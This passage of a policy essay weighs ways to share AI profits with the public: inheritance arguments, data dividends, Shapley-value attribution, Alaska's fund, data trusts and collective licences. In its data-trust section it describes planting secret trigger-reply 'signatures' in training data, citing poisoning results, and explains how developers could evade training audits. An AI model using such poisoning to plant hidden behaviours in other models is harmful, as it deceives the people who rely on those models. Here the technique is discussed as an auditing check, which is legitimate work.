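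Simon accepted this, and his tax would have applied to everybody. The philosopher Van Parijs, whose case for a basic income Simon was supporting, also rejected Alperovitz's suggestion that shared ownership could justify funding a basic income only from dividends. The inheritance version is therefore an argument for taxing income in general. It could support a high tax on Anthropic's profits, but it doesn't justify taking half of Anthropic's stock while leaving an equally profitable drug company alone.

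One reply is that AI differs in scale. A dentist learned from perhaps a few hundred books, whereas a developer copies trillions of words and can sell the result worldwide. But the dentist depends just as completely on inherited knowledge. The greater scale leads to larger profits, and an ordinary tax already takes more from larger profits. It would also apply to landowners and highly paid researchers, who benefit from the same inheritance.

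Another reply is that AI competes with the people whose work it learned from. A company that asks departing employees to train their replacements at least pays them for that time. Translators whose published work trained a model to translate were not paid for that training, and now they face a cheaper competitor. This separates AI from most uses of inherited knowledge, which don't take work from the people who produced it. But the reply supports only the labour version of the argument, and only for translators whose work was online. The others may lose just as much income without having contributed anything to the model.

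The best reason to treat AI differently concerns wages, and neither Simon nor Alperovitz and Daly needed it for the economy they described.

 

Most people receive their share of the inheritance through wages. An American today earns far more than one who worked just as hard in 1870, because employers pay for what a worker can do with modern knowledge. If AI did most of the work, that income would go to whoever owned the models, the chips and the land, and people who lived on wages would lose their share. The public's claim would grow as wages disappeared, however the developers had got their data, as it would under the argument from common ownership.

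### Who should get the money

Many of the people who made the training data are dead. In most rich countries copyright passes to an author's heirs for 70 years and then ends, so nobody collects royalties for Euclid or Jane Austen. Supporters of the inheritance version have to explain why living people should collect a share of the wealth from this work. Their best answer is that shareholders didn't earn the inheritance either, and that equal shares are the fairest way to divide something nobody has a special claim to. By that reasoning, everyone alive should get a share, whatever country they live in.

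The size of each payment depends heavily on who receives one. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. If all of that went to individuals, the payments would be roughly as follows.

| Recipients | Number of people | Payment per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | $1,030 |
| Everyone in the world | 8.2 billion | $43 |
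| Creators, if 50 million qualify | 50 million | $7,000 |

The global payment looks trivial to an American, but it is two weeks' income for somebody living on $3 a day.

The case for paying only Americans rests mostly on institutions. American courts, universities and capital markets helped these firms grow, and the internet began as an American defence department project. Simon's social capital is largely of this kind, and he explicitly left justice between nations aside. The United States also has the power to tax the firms, and its voters may reasonably want help if AI takes their jobs. These are decent reasons for a national fund, but they have little to do with who wrote the training data. Alperovitz said in a lecture for the Schumacher Center for a New Economics that even a whole nation's contribution at any one time is minuscule compared with what it inherits from the past. *The AI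 Dividend*, a short response to a proposal by the security expert Bruce Schneier, objects that people outside the United States supplied data too, and that on the internet "the public is global".

Language gives a rough idea of where the data came from. English made up about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data, by OpenAI's count in 2020, and it is the main language of a little over 40% of the pages in Common Crawl's recent archives. Neither figure measures the American share, because most of the world's well over a billion English speakers live outside the United States. But they show that a global payment in proportion to contribution would be very unequal. Hindi has around 600 million speakers but accounts for only about 0.2% of Common Crawl's pages, so its speakers would get almost nothing.

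The inheritance version would treat them much better. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes sharing AI profits as a way to acknowledge "centuries of human effort" in the training data and to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach "all of humanity, ideally". It also discusses the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment under which a firm would give away part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is more than $1 trillion a year, so no firm would owe anything yet.

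Governments could share the money without waiting for such a windfall, but they would have to agree on how. Lamchek warns that if each country taxed the data passing through its own cables and data centres, the countries with the most infrastructure would collect the most. He suggests learning from proposals for a United Nations tax convention, which would treat a multinational's worldwide income as one pool and divide the right to tax it using a formula based on, for example, each country's share of the firm's workers and sales. Such a formula would still give little to a poor country where the firm has few workers or sales, so he wants one that developing countries also accept as fair.

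Payments to particular occupations fit the labour version best. Writers, illustrators, translators and programmers did work that developers can at least partly identify, and many of them now compete with the models. But the person who did the work often doesn't control the rights to it. A newspaper usually owns its reporters' articles, and a platform can sell access to its users' posts. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* notes that some large companies already get paid for their data, while most of the text comes from authors who aren't paid. A fund for translators could avoid the rights problem by paying every translator directly, including those who never published anything, but that would be closer to unemployment insurance than to payment for a contribution.

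## Data dividends and the value of a contribution

A data dividend is a payment to people, funded by charges on firms that profit from data people produced. It comes in two versions, which politicians often mix up. One works like a royalty and pays each person according to what their data added to a model. The other pays everybody the same amount, as Alaska does with part of the earnings from its oil fund. A royalty fits the argument that producing data is unpaid work, but it requires measuring each person's contribution. An equal payment avoids that measurement, but it can't reward people who contributed more.

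### What became of Newsom's proposal

Newsom announced the idea in February 2019, telling Californians that "your data has value and it belongs to you", as Fox Business reported in *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California*. He gave no hint whether this meant a tax on technology firms, a refund to their customers or something else, according to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*. StateScoop reported that month that Common Sense, an advocacy group that backed the plan, was still looking for a legislator to turn it into a bill.

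California never adopted a data dividend. The speech did prompt a group of researchers to design one, but their plan, described below, was very different from sending each person a cheque for their data. Newsom's thinking has since changed. In May he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which doesn't mention a data dividend. In it he asks officials for ways to make AI serve the public better. One option is to direct part of AI companies' revenue to useful AI projects that the market wouldn't fund, rather than to people. A month later he called for a public stake in AI, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax* (2026).

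Other politicians have also moved from claims about data to proposals for public shares in AI companies. The Sanders bill would use a fund of AI stock to make direct payments and pay for public services, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, told a crowd that if AI companies use people's collective intellectual property, "then we want our royalty checks". But his plan would give every American citizen a piece of the companies, as Knight (2026) reported in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*.

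### Two ways to value a source

The obvious way to value a source of data is to train the model without it and see how much worse the model gets. That difference is called the source's leave-one-out value.

Suppose a model learns from three sources, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, so a model trained on either or both is worth 60. A model trained on C alone is worth 30, and one trained on C and at least one of the duplicates is worth 100. Removing only A or only B leaves the value at 100, because the other duplicate is still there. Removing C reduces it to 60. The leave-one-out values of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 40. They add up to only 40 of the model's 100, and the owners of A and B get nothing, even though removing both sources would reduce the model's value to 30.

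The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Imagine that the sources arrive one at a time and each is credited with the value it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is a source's average credit over every possible order of arrival:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of sources, *v* is the value of a model trained on a given group of them, and the sum covers every group *S* that doesn't contain source *i*. The last bracket is the value *i* adds to the group. The first is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

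| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| **Average** | **31.7** | **31.7** | **36.7** |

These values add up to 100, apart from rounding. Identical sources get identical credit, and a source that never adds anything gets none. Shapley proved that only this formula has those three properties and also gives consistent results when two valuations are added.

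The Shapley split still isn't obviously fair. Without B, A would get 65 and C would get 35. If B is a pirate site that copied A, B gets 31.7 and A loses more than half of its payment. The formula treats authors and copyists alike because it measures only how much the model gains from their data. People copy popular text thousands of times on the web, so anyone running a payment scheme would have to work out who wrote each passage before using Shapley values.

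### Why exact values are out of reach

Three sources can form eight groups, counting the empty one, so an exact calculation needs at most eight models. Forty sources can form more than a trillion groups. Leave-one-out needs far fewer models, only one extra per source, but a web crawl contains billions of pages. If one training run cost $10 million, leaving out each of a billion pages in turn would cost $10 quadrillion, nearly a hundred times the world's annual output.

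Even somebody who could afford this would mostly be measuring noise. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models if the software shuffles the pages differently, and that difference is usually much larger than the effect of one page.

Researchers therefore estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. A common tool is the influence function, which uses the trained model to predict how its errors would change. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, compared these predictions with the results of actual retraining. The average correlation was 0.93 for a very simple kind of model, 0.63 for a slightly more complex one, and 0.24 for a small neural network. For the neural network's 50 most influential examples, the correlation rose to 0.79. The method can therefore find the few most influential examples,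 but it is a poor basis for paying the people who contributed the rest.

### Tracing answers to training data

Newer methods work on much larger models. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, searches 4.6 trillion tokens of a language model's training data for word-for-word matches with its answer, usually within seconds. A match helps in checking where a phrase may have come from, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. The same phrase may appear on thousands of pages, and the model may have learned the fact from a page that put it differently.

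In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google estimated which passages in a training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens had most influenced the factual answers of a model with eight billion parameters. The influential passages often didn't contain the fact, and keyword search was better at finding passages that did. A royalty scheme would have to choose between paying for pages that state a fact and paying for pages that shaped the model. Most people would probably expect it to pay for the first kind, but the second is closer to what "contribution" means.

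*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, avoids retraining by estimating each example's effect at every step of a single run and adding up the results. In a test on a small language model, passages kept much of their value even after heavy rewording, which suggests that checking for copied phrases would miss many contributions. Around 16% of the training text had a negative value. The values apply only to that run, so if the developer had shuffled the data differently, some people's payments based on them would have changed for a reason those people could not see as fair.

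According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez argue that a payment scheme needs only workable estimates for each kind of contributor, not for individual pages. Developers already choose how much of each kind of data to use, and they already measure how performance improves with more data. The proportions would determine how to divide the money between, for example, code, news and forums, and the performance gains would determine the total.

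This approach looks feasible because it uses figures that developers already produce, but it leaves two hard decisions to others. News sites must still divide the news share among themselves and their reporters, and somebody must decide which human writers, if any, should get credit for synthetic data.

### Data's share of the whole

All these methods divide credit among pieces of data. They cannot determine how much of a model's value comes from data as a whole, because data, computing and algorithms are complements, so the value of each depends on the others.

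Suppose a model needs three inputs, including data and computing, and would be worth nothing if any one were missing. Leave-one-out, which is the same subtraction Simon used, credits each input with the model's whole value. Shapley gives each a third, but that share depends on how people list the inputs, even when the model stays the same. Listing chips and electricity separately, instead of as computing, makes four essential inputs and reduces data's share to a quarter. If data is then also split into books and web pages, both essential, there are five inputs and data gets two-fifths.

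In practice, a developer can make up for somewhat less data with more computing, so it can measure what a little more of either would add. But the value of one more page may be close to zero for a model already trained on trillions of words, and measuring it doesn't show who deserves credit for the first trillion. Vincent (2026), who also led the 2019 work, expects attribution to stay imperfect, partly because even the design of the product affects what a model can do. Any percentage in a law would therefore be a political choice, as other tax rates are.

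### What the 2019 simulations found

Vincent, Li, Renee Zha and Brent Hecht wanted to know what would happen if a government did pay people by the value of their data. They listed six choices such a government would have to make:

- where the money comes from
- who runs the scheme
- which AI tasks it covers
- whether it pays for past data, future data or both
- whether it pays individuals or funds shared projects
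- how it values each piece of data

They then simulated payments for past data using ten well-known datasets, each with between 242 and about 420,000 training examples. The tasks included predicting a person's income, judging credit risks, detecting heart disease and sorting product reviews. Each person supplied one record in eight of the datasets, but could supply many in the other two, which contained Amazon and Yelp reviews.

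The simulation estimated how much each record helped or harmed the model, and then had to turn those scores into payments. Since some scores were negative and nobody wanted to send people bills, Vincent and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. For four imaginary records with scores of +3, +1, 0 and −1, they would divide the money like this:

| Method | +3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
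| Shift: raise all scores until the lowest is zero | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Absolute value: pay for harm as well as help | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Clipping: pay nothing for harm | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Binning: pay the better half double | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

Paying for harm is less strange than it sounds, because a record that confuses a model can reveal a fault in it.

With thousands of records, the choice between shifting, absolute value and clipping greatly affected how equal the payments were. Vincent and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one person gets everything. Income in the United States scored 39.1. In the one-record datasets, shifting produced nearly equal payments, but absolute value and clipping sometimes produced scores of around 80. In one case a small group received 25 to 50 times the average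 payment.

In the review datasets, payments were very unequal even with shifting, mostly because a few people write most of the reviews. Paying a flat amount per review was about as unequal. When Vincent and colleagues instead added up each person's scores before shifting them, the Gini index never rose above 1.6, which is so close to equal that a government could skip the calculation and send everyone the same amount.

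The payments also differed by group. In the income dataset, the absolute-value method gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In the German credit dataset, it gave people under 40 1.5 times as much as older people. On average, the lower-paid group got 24% of the other group's median payment with clipping, 56% with absolute value and 70% with binning. Only shifting avoided large gaps. Because the records only described people, higher payments reflected how useful their age, sex or other traits were to the model, not how hard they had worked.

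The paper was a working draft that used small classification models, so it doesn't show how payments for a large language model would turn out. The Gini figures also describe only the dividend, and a very unequal dividend could still reduce overall inequality if the biggest contributors were poor. But the concentration in the review data would probably carry over to a large language model, since a few people also write most of Wikipedia and most forum posts.

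### A coarse charge and a coarse payment

Vincent, Hecht and other researchers wrote a plan in response to Newsom's speech. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, published the final version in 2021 as *A Data Dividend that Works*. The researchers say people should think of "our data" rather than "my data", because the value comes from combining many people's records.

The California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) proposed a coarse tax because nobody had a reliable way to price a unit of data. Firms store data in different formats and keep finding new uses for it. The tax would depend on how many Californians a firm held data on, with a threshold so that only the most data-dependent firms would pay. It would apply to revenue from California, because many of these firms had large sales and little profit. The paper also proposed a separate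 tax on selling personal data to third parties.

They wanted a coarse payment because there was no agreed method for valuing individual contributions, and the 2019 simulations suggested that the available methods could increase inequality. Paying people for data might also push the poorest to give up the most privacy. The California Data Dividends Working Group rejected equal cheques as well, because they would be tiny. It guessed that a modest tax might raise $1.31 billion a year, a tenth of California's corporate tax revenue, or about $33 per resident. It preferred to spend the money on education, internet access and savings accounts for newborn children.

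The case against valuing each person's contribution is strong, and stronger than the case against equal cheques. The sum would be small even if the state spent it on services instead. In *State of the State*, Newsom (2019) planned to spend more than $80 billion on schools the following year, and the new tax would have added less than 2% to that. The plan for savings accounts drew on a proposal to give the poorest quarter of children $50,000 to $60,000 each at birth. At $50,000 each, the tax would have covered about 26,000 of the roughly 450,000 babies born in the state each year. Targeting a small sum at the people who need it most is sensible, but the reason is their poverty and has little to do with who produced the data.

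The number of users is also a poor measure of how much a language model depends on public text. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may have trained on the same web pages as a rival with ten times as many users. Vincent now favours a tax based on what a model can do (see the section on taxes on AI rents).

### A fee of a tenth of a cent per word

Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a national version in 2023, also under the title *The AI Dividend*. Large technology companies would pay $0.001 for each word their models generated in the United States, with similar fees for images. Small firms and hobbyists would pay nothing. The government would divide the money equally among all residents every few months. In return for the fee, companies would get a licence to train on public data, although copyright law would still apply to what the models produced.

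The proposal makes equal payments because even AI developers cannot tell whose writing shaped a given answer, and finding out would be invasive. Paying by the word would also encourage people to publish large amounts of worthless text, probably written by AI.

Schneier and Raghavan expected the fee to pay each American "a couple hundred dollars" a year. To pay everyone $200, companies would have to generate 200,000 words per resident a year, or about 550 a day. That volume was plausible, since Sam Altman said in February 2024 that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day worldwide. The fee on all those words would have raised $36.5 billion a year, or a little over $100 for each American.

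The problem is that a fee of $0.001 a word far exceeds what AI companies charge for the output itself. At three-quarters of a word per token, the fee is $750 per million tokens. In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from the standard version of GPT-4, then the best model available, so the fee was already more than 12 times the price. By late 2025, the fee would have been 75 times the price of GPT-5 output, at $10 per million tokens, and 30 times Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.5, at $25.

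Meanwhile, output has grown at least as fast as prices have fallen. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, including text users entered. If a tenth of that was generated text, and a quarter of the generated text was for American users, the fee on Google alone would be about $290 billion a year, or $860 per American. The total is nearly three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn worldwide at their third-quarter 2026 rate. Nobody would pay that much, because customers would switch to open models on their own computers or use AI much less.

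A fee that companies could afford would raise far less. Ten percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at the same rate, is about $11 billion a year. Divided among 340 million Americans, that is $32 each, almost exactly what the California group had expected from its tax. Including Google, Microsoft and Meta would raise the figure, but reaching $200 would take a much bigger industry or a much higher fee.

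A fee per word also charges for the wrong things. Many models now write long chains of reasoning that the user never sees, and agents write code that other programs read. A legal opinion worth $1,000 would incur the same fee as an equally long automatic summary worth a fraction of a cent. A percentage of revenue would avoid this, but neither fee would fall only on economic rent. If competition has already pushed prices close to cost, developers have to pass the fee on, and heavy users of AI end up paying for everyone's dividend. Some people may like that result, but it wouldn't take back a windfall from developers.

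### Equity for contributors

A share of operating profits would have paid contributors nothing over the first nine months of 2026, but equity in the companies would have been worth a great deal. RadicalxChange, a group that grew out of Weyl's work, therefore proposes giving equity in models to the people who supply their training data.

Anthropic's leaders discussed much the same idea in 2021. An internal memo, made public through the copyright lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*, warned that large AI companies were using many people's labour, keeping the profits and eventually making that labour obsolete. It proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which contributors would hold shares in proportion to what they put in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the margin that the world might adopt such an arrangement anyway, but only after "a bunch of hatred, threats,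 and mutual acrimony".

No developer has tried it. RadicalxChange says this is because one company can't afford to give away equity while its rivals train on the same material for free, and because American antitrust law discourages contributors from organising to demand it. This explanation fits the economics of open data quite well. RadicalxChange wants Congress to let contributors bargain as a group, an approach discussed in the section on data trusts and collective licences.

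Equity has some advantages over cash. Contributors would gain from a model's later success and have a reason to keep supplying good data instead of blocking crawlers. If contributors had held 10% of Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading, their shares would have been worth about $175 billion, or $1,750 each if split equally among 100 million people.

But equity changes only the form of the payment. Somebody still has to decide who the 100 million are and how many shares each gets, which involves all the difficulties of valuing contributions. RadicalxChange wants payments to go mostly to data that measurably improves a model. That would reward useful new data, but it would also concentrate the shares, perhaps as much as in the 2019 simulations, and people whose old forum posts duplicate thousands of others would get almost nothing.

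Shares in a single model would also lose value quickly, since open models tend to match it within months. Contributors would need a stake in the whole company, even though its later models might barely use their data. RadicalxChange itself warns against giving shares directly to ordinary citizens, because well-connected buyers in 1990s Russia bought such shares cheaply within weeks. A translator who needs to pay the rent might sell just as fast. Contributors could hold their shares through a fund that isn't allowed to sell them, but the scheme would then look more like the public funds covered in the section on public shareholding than like a royalty.

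### Alaska's equal payments

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, children included, an equal dividend every year since 1982. The state puts a share of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays the dividend from the fund's investment earnings. Payments have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-off supplement for energy costs. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first, but after inflation it buys about a third as much.

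The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in the share of Alaskans who had jobs after the state began paying its dividend. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same employment trends before 1982. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Employment probably held up partly because people spent the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. The result suggests that a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year doesn't stop people from working, but it can't show what they would do if a dividend covered all their living costs.

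The dividend has reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, of the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents above the poverty line each year. A family of five receives five dividends, so even a modest amount per person can matter a lot to a poor household with children. At $32 per person, the same family would get $160.

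Its political record is more mixed. In a 1999 vote, 83% of Alaskans rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and for decades politicians hardly dared to cut the dividend. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment to help close a budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the veto was legal, because the legislature has to approve the money each year regardless of the formula. Under the old formula, the 2025 dividend would have been about $3,800.

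The California group feared that popular cheques would lead politicians to cut public services. Alaska came close to this in 2019, when Governor Mike Dunleavy, who had campaigned on a much larger dividend, vetoed roughly 40% of the state university's funding. After protests and a campaign to remove him from office, the two sides agreed on a smaller cut spread over three years. Since 2016, though, legislators have mostly done the opposite, repeatedly reducing the dividend to pay for services.

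RadicalxChange argues that a payment lasts only as long as it is politically convenient, whereas ownership is hard to take away. In Alaska, the public owns both the fund and much of the oil land, and the state constitution protects the fund's principal. Public ownership has protected the fund, which is worth more than $80 billion, better than it has protected the payment to individuals, which has shrunk.

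Alaska is also an unusually easy case. The state owned the land at Prudhoe Bay before companies found oil there, so it could charge them royalties, and it had few people to share the money with. Its fund holds more than $100,000 per resident. A national fund with as much per person would need about $37 trillion, more than five times what Sanders's office expects from taking half of the largest AI companies.

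## Data trusts and collective licences

One person who forbids a developer to use their writing has almost no bargaining power, because the developer has trillions of other words. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* therefore recommends that people pool their data in collectives large enough for a refusal to harm the developer. A data trust is a body legally bound to manage data or data rights for its beneficiaries. A collective licence covers the works of many rights holders for one shared fee. Both depend on the ability to withhold data, which is hard to arrange for most training data.

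### What a trust is

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary. A grandfather might put a house in trust for his grandchildren. The trustee becomes the legal owner and can let the house or sell it, but owes the grandchildren a duty of loyalty. If the trustee lets the house cheaply to a friend, the grandchildren can sue.

*Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) adapted the legal trust to data. People would pool the rights they already have under laws such as the GDPR, which lets them see, move or delete data about themselves. Each person would be both settlor and beneficiary, and the trustees would use everyone's rights together when negotiating with companies. The paper argued against treating data as private property, partly because other people often have legitimate uses for it. There would be many trusts with different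 aims, and people could switch between them. One might share medical records generously with researchers while another refused.

Delacroix and Lawrence mainly wanted to protect people from surveillance and manipulation, and thought money was a poor remedy for either. Their trust also fits only some training data. The GDPR covers data about people, so a trust could bargain over chat logs or social media posts, but it would have little control over a novel or an encyclopaedia article. Copyright gives more control over those works, and collecting societies have managed it for more than a century.

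| Body | What people pool | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Rights over personal data | Trustees with a duty of loyalty | Mostly pilots |
| Data cooperative | Their data | Members, usually with one vote each | MIDATA, for Swiss health data |
| Data union | Bargaining power, including the threat to stop supplying data | Organisers or elected leaders | Mostly small start-ups |
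| Collecting society | Copyrights | A board that rights holders elect | GEMA, for German music |

### What the pilots found

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran three government-funded pilots of data trusts between December 2018 and March 2019. One was about sharing wildlife recordings to fight illegal trade, another was about food waste, and the third was about data on energy use, parking and electric-car charging in the London borough of Greenwich. The ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts around the world. It concluded that trusts are suitable when the parties' interests conflict, for example between academics who collect wildlife recordings and developers who want to build apps with them. It also concluded that trusts give individuals and small organisations more say.

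These three feasibility studies lasted under four months. The ODI's chief executive said afterwards that the wildlife project still needed money for its next phase. The studies tried to get organisations to share more data, but a trust that bargains with AI developers must be able to withhold it. They show that organisations like the idea, but not whether a trust can make a large company pay.

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a waterfront district in Toronto full of sensors. In 2018 it proposed that an independent "civic data trust" control the data they collected. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned that October because other firms in the district would not have had to remove identifying details at source. Sidewalk later renamed the body an "urban data trust" and conceded that it wouldn't be a trust in the legal sense. Many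 residents distrusted the plan because Sidewalk wanted the data and had also designed the body meant to restrain the company. The public agency in charge of the site made Sidewalk drop the proposed trust in 2019, and the company abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty.

Most of the organisations that have lasted aren't legal trusts. A report on data trusts by Aapti, ODI and GPAI studied MIDATA; Driver's Seat, a drivers' cooperative; and Open Humans, a non-profit through which people share data with researchers. The best-known British example, UK Biobank, is a charity that manages the health data of more than 500,000 volunteers. It grants access to approved researchers and doesn't pay the volunteers, who joined to help medicine. None of these organisations has negotiated a share of an AI developer's revenue.

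### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would control commercial developers' access to training data on behalf of the whole public. Its trustees would represent a range of interests and report to the legislature, but would be about as independent of the government as a central bank.

The trust would first collect the data. It would crawl the web itself, perhaps building on Common Crawl, and document what it found. It would also ask people to transfer the data that platforms hold about them, or the government would order the platforms to hand it over. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023), a shorter article about Britain, adds material from the BBC and the British Library to these sources.

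Crawling the web is the easiest way for the trust to collect data, but it gives the trust no bargaining power, because developers made their own copies years ago and can make more. Data from platforms would be worth more, but a single body that held a country's messages and search histories would be a tempting target. Chan and colleagues themselves worry that a government could pressure the trust to release private data to train a model for its intelligence services.

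Next, the trust has to control access. Chan and colleagues rejected a ban on crawling, since researchers and archives need it too, and suggested three ways to bring developers in:

- A law could require the trust's permission before anyone trains a commercial model on web data.
- The trust could certify models that use only its data, as Fair Trade labels do for coffee.
- The trust could offer clean, documented data and legal cover for the large part of the web that carries no licence.

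Certification would work only if enough customers paid extra for it, and there is little sign of that. The legal cover is valuable only while training without permission is risky, and American courts have already reduced that risk. The remaining option is a law giving a trust a monopoly on permission. The trust could then charge almost anything, but its power would come entirely from the legislature, which could have imposed a tax instead.

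The trust couldn't keep its data scarce either. Training through a remote connection would be impractical, so each developer would need a full copy. If a developer leaked its copy, the trust could only sue.

### Checking what a model learned from

A developer might take the trust's data and secretly add its own. Chan and colleagues propose three checks.

One way for a trust to check that a developer trained a model on its data is to hide "digital signatures" in the data, each pairing an unusual input with a secret reply. A model trained on the data should produce the reply when the trust enters the input. Earlier experiments showed that altering 0.01% of a collection of captioned images can make a model trained on it give a chosen response. But a developer could pass this test even if it also trained the model on its own data. Chan and colleagues also weren't sure that any method could produce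 signatures that are hard to find, that a model reliably learns in one pass through the data, and that don't make the model worse.

The second check, called proof of learning, looks for extra data. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust confirms that the first copy had random weights, so that the developer can't start from a model trained on something else. It then picks some intervals, repeats the training for those and compares the results. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original run. If that run cost $500 million, checking 2% of it would cost $10 million, and a developer could hide extra data in the other 98%. Nobody had found a way of choosing intervals that provably catches cheating.

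Finally, the trust has to confirm that the model the developer sells is the one the trust checked. It could give the developer's cloud company a digital fingerprint of the approved model, and the company would refuse to run any other. A developer with its own data centres could avoid this check. The trust would then have to put secret questions to both the approved model and the one on sale and compare their answers, which it can do only if it has a copy of the approved model.

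All three checks have become harder since 2023. Developers update models constantly, and some merge several versions into one, as the K2 Team did. Synthetic data is a bigger problem. Chan and colleagues expected it to weaken the trust, and it already makes up nearly half of the K2 Team's pre-training data. A developer could use an old model trained on an unlicensed crawl to generate billions of pages, then train its next model on them. To prevent this, the trust would have to ban synthetic data from older models, which would put licensed developers far behind everyone else.

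Chan and colleagues weren't very worried about open models because they expected a lack of money, computing power and talent to keep them well behind closed ones. The best open model, which is Chinese, is now about three months behind the best closed models. A national trust would have to stop local cloud companies from offering it, or their customers could avoid the royalty by switching to it.

### Royalties and a dividend

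In the last two steps, the trust negotiates a share of each model's revenue and pays it out. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that an image generator's royalty could go to a fund that gives grants to artists. Chan and Bradley also propose a "Digital Commons Dividend" for the public and the occupations that AI disrupts most, and compare it to George's tax on land values. A royalty would start paying immediately, which is a clear advantage over a windfall tax. It would also rise automatically if AI took over more paid work.

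The sums would be modest at first. OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. If a twentieth of that came from Britain, a 10% royalty on British sales would raise $540 million, or about $8 per resident, before deducting the cost of crawling and checks.

Even developers that make no profit would owe a royalty on revenue. The royalty is also a poor way to compensate for unemployment, one of the proposal's aims, because a model trained only on licensed works would displace the same workers.

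### Who can refuse

Any pool of data or works, public or private, has to stop its members from selling separately. Suppose ten news archives are equally good, and a developer needs any three of them and would pay up to 90 in total. If all ten bargain together, they can demand 90 and get 9 each. But three of them could leave and sell for 15 each. They would get more, the developer would save 45, and the other seven would get nothing. Those seven would then offer to sell for less, and the price would fall toward zero.

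Data Leverage Newsletter points out that people can break a strike of this kind without meaning to. If a group of textbook writers is bargaining with a developer and a university releases similar textbooks for free, the developer no longer needs the writers. The newsletter also argues that any new rules should leave Wikipedia and open-source projects free to give their work away. This is surely right, but it means that free releases will always be able to undercut this kind of bargaining.

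Competition law is another obstacle in the United States. It exempts employees' unions but usually treats independent writers who agree on a price as a cartel, which is why RadicalxChange wants Congress to change the law. Even if writers could bargain together, the other side could still refuse to buy. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from its Canadian services.

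Copyright law determines who can refuse to let their work be used for training. In the United States, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and needed no permission, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta but suggested that authors might often win if they could show that AI output was flooding the market for their books. Other judges don't have to follow Alsup's ruling, and dozens of similar cases have been filed. For now, American rights holders can charge for access to works that developers can't easily obtain lawfully, but they have much less power over training itself.

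In the European Union, a commercial developer may copy anything it can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The opt-out helps those who control a website or manage a large catalogue, but a person who posts on a platform usually can't edit its robots.txt. Collecting societies have also begun to win in court. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA over song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

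### Voluntary and compulsory licences

Collective licences avoid the impractical paperwork of obtaining a million separate permissions. A radio station, for example, pays a society that represents songwriters, and the society divides the money among them using records of what stations played. Sweden's music society, STIM, began licensing songs for AI training in this way in 2025.

Voluntary licences cover only works whose owners have joined. The Nordic countries have long had a partial solution, the extended collective licence. Once a collecting society represents enough of a profession, the law lets it license everyone else's work too, but anyone can opt out.

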